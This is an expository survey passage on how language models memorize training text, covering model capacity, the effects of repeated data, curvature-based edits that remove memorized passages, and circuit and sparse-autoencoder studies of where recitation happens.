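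Models memorize some texts much more than others, which the average number of bits per sequence doesn't show. In a model with 20 million parameters, the training texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized, even though the model had seen no duplicates of them. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage from its first token alone. With enough training data, the models completed typical passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so Morris and colleagues attribute all the successful completions to generalization.

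The same ratio of capacity to data predicts how well someone can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training set. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their small models and tested it on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the larger model scored 0.96 when it had room for about 300 bits per sequence and 0.55 when it had room for about 33. The predictions for the six test runs were off by 0.4 to 9.3 percentage points. These results support using the ratio for larger models, but they don't test where the test loss peaks.

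### Repeated text and the loss of model capacity

Hernandez and colleagues deliberately repeated some training data, whereas Morris and colleagues removed duplicates. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% drawn from a small set of repeated text. As in the earlier experiments with repeated documents, damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well on new text as one half its size. Fewer repeats were enough to harm larger models. When repeated text made up 90% of the tokens, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training, as in double descent. The damage was greatest when the loss on the repeated text was approaching zero.

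Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with a trade-off like the one in Jermyn's toy models, where a repeated example displaced a feature when that lowered the training loss. They put the typical loss of an 800-million-parameter model at 2.0 and that of a 400-million-parameter model at 2.2. A model that gives up half its effective size to memorize the repeated text perfectly has an average loss of

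0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where the repeated text fits in the model but uses a large part of its capacity, which matches the reasoning given earlier for the toy model.

Capacity figures from later work allow a rough check of this. The repeated text contained 100 million tokens, or about 290 million bits at 2.9 bits per token. That would fill only a tenth of the model at 3.6 bits per parameter, and more than a third at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 exposures. The second estimate better matches the conditions, but it is still less than the half that the model seemed to lose. Memorizing text in limited training time may use more of a model's capacity than the information in the text requires.

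Repeated data also damaged some abilities more than others. With 3% repeated data at the worst number of repeats, models did about as well on new text as models 1.15 times smaller, but on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied eleven times in a row, they did only as well as models three times smaller. Copying relies partly on induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way. These circuits work on any text, so they are a clear case of generalization, and repeated data weakened them more than it weakened the model overall. This resembles the displaced features in Jermyn's models, but Hernandez and colleagues measured how well the circuits worked, not whether memorized text had taken over their directions.

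Repeating training examples sometimes helps. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) compares ways to use a fixed amount of training on mathematical problems. Models trained for 30 passes over a smaller dataset did much better than models trained for one to four passes over a larger one. Repeating a random subset of the data more often than the rest also helped, as long as each training batch mixed repeated and new examples. Repetition can help a model find a mathematical rule because the rule applies to every problem, whereas an exact passage of text is useful mainly when the same passage comes up again.

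### What sets the position of the peak

In both the toy model and the language models, test loss peaks between memorizing and generalizing, but different things seem to determine where. In the language models of Morris and colleagues, the peak comes when the data exceed the model's capacity. In the toy model, it falls between the point where training stops finding good ways to store examples and the point where the model learns features. Jermyn found that the second point depends on how often each feature has appeared. A peak on random sequences can't depend on feature frequency, because random sequences contain no features that could recur.

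At the peak, the language models were just reaching the limit of how many training sequences they could memorize, whereas the toy networks trained by Sun and colleagues had failed to fit their data long before the peak and by then reconstructed almost nothing. If Morris and colleagues kept the training schedule from their first experiment, a model trained on 100,000 sequences would have seen each one about 20,000 times, so limited training time is unlikely to have caused the peak on text.

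However, Song and Ye compared learning speeds and found that capacity alone doesn't decide when a transformer generalizes. Training time can matter for text too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes small text diffusion models trained on Wikipedia text to fill in missing characters. The models began to copy their training text only after a training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and their loss on new text rose suddenly when the copying began.

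An experiment could test whether capacity or recurrence sets the double descent peak in language models. Researchers could build artificial texts from a fixed set of phrases and vary how often each phrase recurs, adjusting the number of texts to keep the total information constant. The peak should stay at the same amount of information if capacity sets it, but should move if models need to see a phrase a certain number of times, as in the toy model.

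Even a precise match between capacity and the peak would not show that language models memorize in superposition, because capacity in bits measures how much a model stores, not how it stores it. The measurements do rule out the simplest kind of lookup table, with a separate neuron for each sequence. One model from Morris and colleagues, with four layers and a width of 256, could store 13 million bits, or about 18,000 random sequences. In the standard design, such a model has only 4,096 neurons in its MLP layers, so the sequences must share neurons or use other parts of the network. The model could store each sequence along a separate direction, as in the toy model's polygons, or store them all through many small changes to the weights, without a separate direction for any sequence.

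## Where language models keep memorized text

Measuring a language model's capacity doesn't show whether it stores each memorized passage along its own direction. Researchers have studied this by removing parts of trained models and by tracing activations while the models reproduce memorized text.

### What the toy model would predict

If language models stored memorized text the way the toy model stores training examples, each memorized passage would have a direction in some hidden layer. That direction would involve many neurons, which would also be used in the directions for unrelated passages and ordinary features. It would almost never be active, because only its own passage would activate it.

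Olah imagines that a feature for one exact sequence of tokens would predict the next token. He expects it could also help predict later tokens through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text.

Deleting such a direction should stop the model from reciting one passage and barely affect its recall of the others, while deleting a single neuron should slightly impair its recall of many passages.

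It's less clear how closely a prompt would have to match the stored text. A toy model that stores many examples as directions around a circle responds only to an almost exact match, because the directions are so close together. If a larger hidden space kept them nearly perpendicular, a partial match could also activate them.

### Sorting weight directions by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence about how the weights store memorized data. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. A small change to certain weights can stop the model from reciting a memorized passage, so the loss computed on that passage alone is sharply curved.

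Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts instead, which reverses the pattern. The average curvature along a weight direction d is approximately

average of (g·d)²

where g records how much each weight affects the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose a direction affects only one text in a million, with a squared effect of 1,000. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction with a squared effect of only 1 on every text has an average curvature of 1. The weights behind one memorized passage therefore look flat on average, because other texts don't use them.

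Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC on one weight matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations a entering each matrix and the gradients e at its output. They then found perpendicular directions v that describe how the activations vary, and perpendicular directions u that do the same for the gradients. Each pair gives a component of the matrix that reads from v and writes to u, with an estimated curvature of

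(average of (u·e)²) × (average of (v·a)²)

They sorted the components by this product. The procedure doesn't need to know which texts the model has memorized.

The approximation treats activations and gradients as independent, which makes narrow components look even flatter than they are. If both are large only on the same one text in a million, the true average includes a factor of one in a million, but the product of their separate averages includes that factor twice.

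### Activations on memorized and ordinary data

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They found 1,000 training passages for which the model, given the first 64 tokens, could correctly predict the next 48. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions had 23% higher activation on memorized passages than on ordinary text. The most curved tenth had 26% higher activation on ordinary text.

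These differences are modest, and memorization may not explain all of them. The paper's examples of memorized passages include lists of HTML tags, verb tables and the contents of a software course. Such text might activate rarely used directions even in a model that had not memorized it, just as strange digits had high scores in Hobbhahn's untrained network.

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Merullo and colleagues trained 86-million-parameter vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images, on ImageNet photographs. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the models could learn only by memorizing them. The images were ordinary, so unusual content can't explain a difference in activation. In the last layer, the most curved tenth of the directions was more than twice as active on images with their original labels as on memorized ones. Stronger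 weight decay usually sharpened the separation. However, memorizing a label takes much less information than memorizing a passage.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tested whether recitation depends on the flat components by setting them to zero in two of the MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer language model. They kept the most curved components, which made up 60% of the total curvature. They used half of the memorized passages to choose these settings, then tested the edited model on the other half and on 512 historical quotations.

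They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on chosen memorized passages while keeping it low on ordinary text. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to remove the directions that a matrix amplifies least, and it uses no data.

| Edit | Web passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
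|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit almost stopped exact recitation. Unlike BalancedSubnet, it also worked well on quotations that weren't used to choose the settings. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 20%. The result doesn't depend entirely on measuring curvature, because SVD did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, though it did worse on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model.

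The edit didn't remove all the memorized text. In a test that perturbed the positions of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, although it lost the second line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth*. The averaging argument may explain why the preamble survived, since a text that appears often enough in the data is no longer flat, but two prompts are too few to establish this.

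In the vision transformer, a similar edit to the first and last layers reduced the share of memorized labels the model returned from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. It had evidently learned features that could classify the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had been overriding them. Liu and Lu found the same in their addition networks, where a learned rule reappeared after they filtered out the memorized answers.

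### Arithmetic and facts in the same directions

The language-model edit affected some abilities much more than others. These are some of the benchmark scores, in percent:

| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
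| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In one school math problem, the edited model reproduced the original reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy at recalling facts from memory barely changed for common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest kind, the heads of companies.

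The flat directions therefore contain both verbatim text and other things that few inputs use, such as rare facts and probably the details of particular calculations. Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues work, compares this to the way people use multiplication tables in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. Merullo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, because precise and sophisticated mechanisms for arithmetic could also look flat if few texts use them.

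BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of 94% of the memorized web passages but left most arithmetic and factual recall intact. The stored text may still be in the model. On memorized prompts, the edited model often repeated one word over and over, which would happen if it still detected the passage and the edit only blocked its recitation.

The toy model predicts flat directions for memorized data, since a direction for one example would barely affect the average loss. But any other structure that few inputs use would also look flat. The edit removed a large group of components at once, so it doesn't show how removing the weights for one passage would affect the others.

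The method also can't reveal superposition directly, because K-FAC describes activations with perpendicular directions. If a model stored thousands of passages in superposition, their directions would overlap, and each would appear as a mixture of many K-FAC directions. The result is evidence that memorized data depend on narrow structure that many weights share, which is consistent with the toy model but also with other explanations.

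### When the separation fails

Part of the separation could have come from the K-FAC approximation. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, instead calculated the curvature exactly for each layer of a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to a standard training set of small photographs and trained the network until it classified every image correctly.

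When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer, the network kept almost all its accuracy on photographs but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly, so the separation is real at least in that layer. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as they restored directions, so no choice of directions removed one without the other.

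The separation also depended on the data they used to measure curvature. For another network, they changed 10% of the photographs' labels to wrong ones. When they measured curvature across all layers on correctly labelled photographs, the most curved directions favoured the true labels. When they included wrongly labelled photographs, this pattern no longer held overall, although some individual layers still showed it.

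This conflicts with the simplest account, in which each memorized label has its own weight direction. Averaging should dilute every such direction, so including the wrong labels should barely change the most curved directions. The memorized labels may share directions, or the network may be so sensitive on those photographs that the effect remains after averaging.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as it memorized the rules in its training set. Removing flat directions from an MLP in the second of its three blocks recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block only made the model worse.

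### Layers and attention heads involved in recitation

Attempts to find one place where language models keep memorized text have produced conflicting answers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes several of these attempts. Stoehr and colleagues linked recitation to one attention head in the lower layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little effect on performance. Merullo and colleagues nearly stopped it by editing MLPs in late layers.

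In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined where models store memorized sequences during training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with published training data and saved copies from throughout training. For each saved copy, they simulated a training step and calculated how much each part of the model contributed to lowering the loss on a given sequence. They studied 64 sequences that the final model could recite and 64 that it could not. Half of the sequences it could recite appeared more than five times in the training data.

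The contributions came from the whole model but were largest in the lower layers and the MLPs. Eichin and colleagues then ranked the parameters outside the vocabulary table by total contribution and set the highest-ranked to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 0.002% of the parameters stopped the model from reciting the 64 sequences and changed the loss on the other sequences by less than 0.1.

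Most of the removed parameters were in attention layers, although most of the learning took place in the MLPs. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop recitation. These results show which parts of a model recitation needs, but the details of each passage could be stored elsewhere. A head that affects dozens of unrelated passages probably does something that all recitation requires, such as gathering information from earlier tokens.

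The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if recitation takes several steps. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare exact recall and later layers turn it into output. Damage to either set of layers would then stop recitation. This is still a hypothesis, partly because the predicted token's probability also rises sharply in the late layers for unmemorized text.

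Eichin and colleagues also found that training on other text tended to undo the weight changes that stored repeated sequences, so the model needed further copies to restore them. Sequences with five or fewer copies instead depended on weight changes roughly perpendicular to those that other text produced, so they survived without many repeats. This fits the idea of rarely used directions, but these directions are in weight space, while the toy model's data-point features are directions in activation space. The simulated training steps also left out the optimizer's running average of past gradients.

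### One feature or many triggers

*Guess or Recall?* also describes work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that certain groups of tokens in the opening of a passage act as triggers. In the lower layers, the model's activations at these tokens encode some of the important words to come, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of the language. A memorized passage would then consist of many small associations rather than Olah's single feature direction.

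*Reason to Rote* (2025) tested whether language models that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems recall them through a lookup mechanism, with particular tokens and intermediate results as the key, or by using information from many tokens and intermediate results. Disabling important attention heads should sharply reduce recall in the first case and do milder damage in the second. The damage was mild and affected many tokens, which favours the second explanation.

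This result doesn't rule out superposition, because information can be distributed in two ways. The toy model distributes each example over its neurons, but it still works like a lookup table because a close enough match retrieves the whole example. *Reason to Rote* found information distributed over parts of the input and the computation. A language model could do both by using many triggers per passage, each with its own direction in superposition.

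### Circuits for starting and continuing a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits involved in recitation in GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on one task. They found 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, recited the next 50 perfectly. They then shortened each opening until the model's output no longer matched the excerpt, and compared activations on either side of that point.

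In one study, researchers found one circuit that starts the recitation of memorized text and another that continues it, each with at most 5% of the model's connections. Only the first could do both. Circuits that prevented recitation also worked on emails, code and web text, whereas those that caused it depended more on the kind of text. This suggests that recitation combines a general mechanism with more specific stored content.

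The analysis treats each head and MLP as one unit, so it can't show whether different passages have different directions inside the same MLP. Many of the excerpts may also be partly predictable, because the paper's examples are mostly short biographies of athletes, which follow a common template.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

Sparse autoencoders are better suited to the question because they break a model's activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

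*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that these features are organized largely around the most common short runs of tokens. In one layer of the small language model GPT-2, about 76% of features activated on some single token, and most responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Some features therefore recognize exact strings, but these are common strings rather than individual memorized passages.

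Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, used sparse autoencoders to suppress recitation. They asked versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels while adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. They report that this reduced recitation with little loss of performance. But they chose the features at random, so although the result shows that disturbing a model's activations can interrupt recitation, it doesn't show that any feature represents a particular novel.

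None of these studies has isolated a feature for one recited passage. This is only weak evidence that such features don't exist, because current methods would probably miss them. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the more features an autoencoder needs before one represents it. Suppose a passage appears 100 times in a trillion tokens, or once in every ten billion. If an autoencoder were trained on a billion tokens of similar text, there would be only about a 10% chance that the passage was included. Even if a feature for the passage formed, Templeton and colleagues would almost certainly have counted it as inactive, because they checked for activity on a sample of ten million tokens. Their autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained.

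Including the passage more often would make a feature easier to find but harder to interpret, because the repetition itself might create the feature. Olah's transcoder developed a data-point feature for a repeated input even though the layer it imitated had none. Wei and colleagues inserted the extra texts into the training data of only some of the Hubble models, so researchers could check for this by training sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model using identical text. If a feature for one passage appeared only in the model that had memorized it, and deleting the feature's direction stopped recitation of that passage alone, this would be strong evidence for a data-point feature.

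### Short sequences in small transformers

Researchers don't yet know how training stores sequences, even in very small networks. Interpretability researchers studied single-layer transformers that had to memorize which label follows each pair of tokens. They chose the labels at random, so the networks had no general rule to learn. The number of pairs a trained network could memorize grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

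The MLP was by far the most important part, and adding one increased the number of pairs by 60% to 373%. Replacing attention with a sum of the two tokens' vectors worked as well or better. This is consistent with the importance of attention heads in Pythia, because a model reciting real text has to combine information from many more positions.

The researchers simplified the network to a sum of token vectors, one layer of ReLU neurons and an output layer, and tried to write its weights by hand. One neuron per label isn't enough. Suppose the pairs AB and CD have a label, but AD and CB don't. Each token adds a fixed amount to a neuron's input, so the inputs for AB and CD add up to the same total as the inputs for AD and CB. No single threshold can therefore separate the first two pairs from the last two.

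Their solution assigns several neurons to each label and lets labels share neurons. The input weights keep all of a label's neurons inactive on every pair that has the label, while activating as many other neurons as possible. Each neuron has a negative connection to each of its labels. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if any of its neurons is active. If a wrong label has ten neurons, each independently inactive half the time, it ties with the correct label about once in a thousand cases.

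The labels are in superposition, since they share neurons, but no neuron or direction represents an individual pair. The network stores a pair only through the combined effect of its two tokens' weights, so it can memorize many sequences in superposition without data-point features. The toy model needs those features to memorize examples because it has to reproduce them whole.

It isn't yet known how trained networks store the pairs, or whether they use this scheme. They can store about 9.7 times as many pairs as the handwritten version when 90% accuracy is enough, and the gap is larger for perfect recall. Keeping the handwritten input weights but training the output weights narrows the gap to about 3.5 times. The work so far has concentrated on matching the trained networks' capacity.
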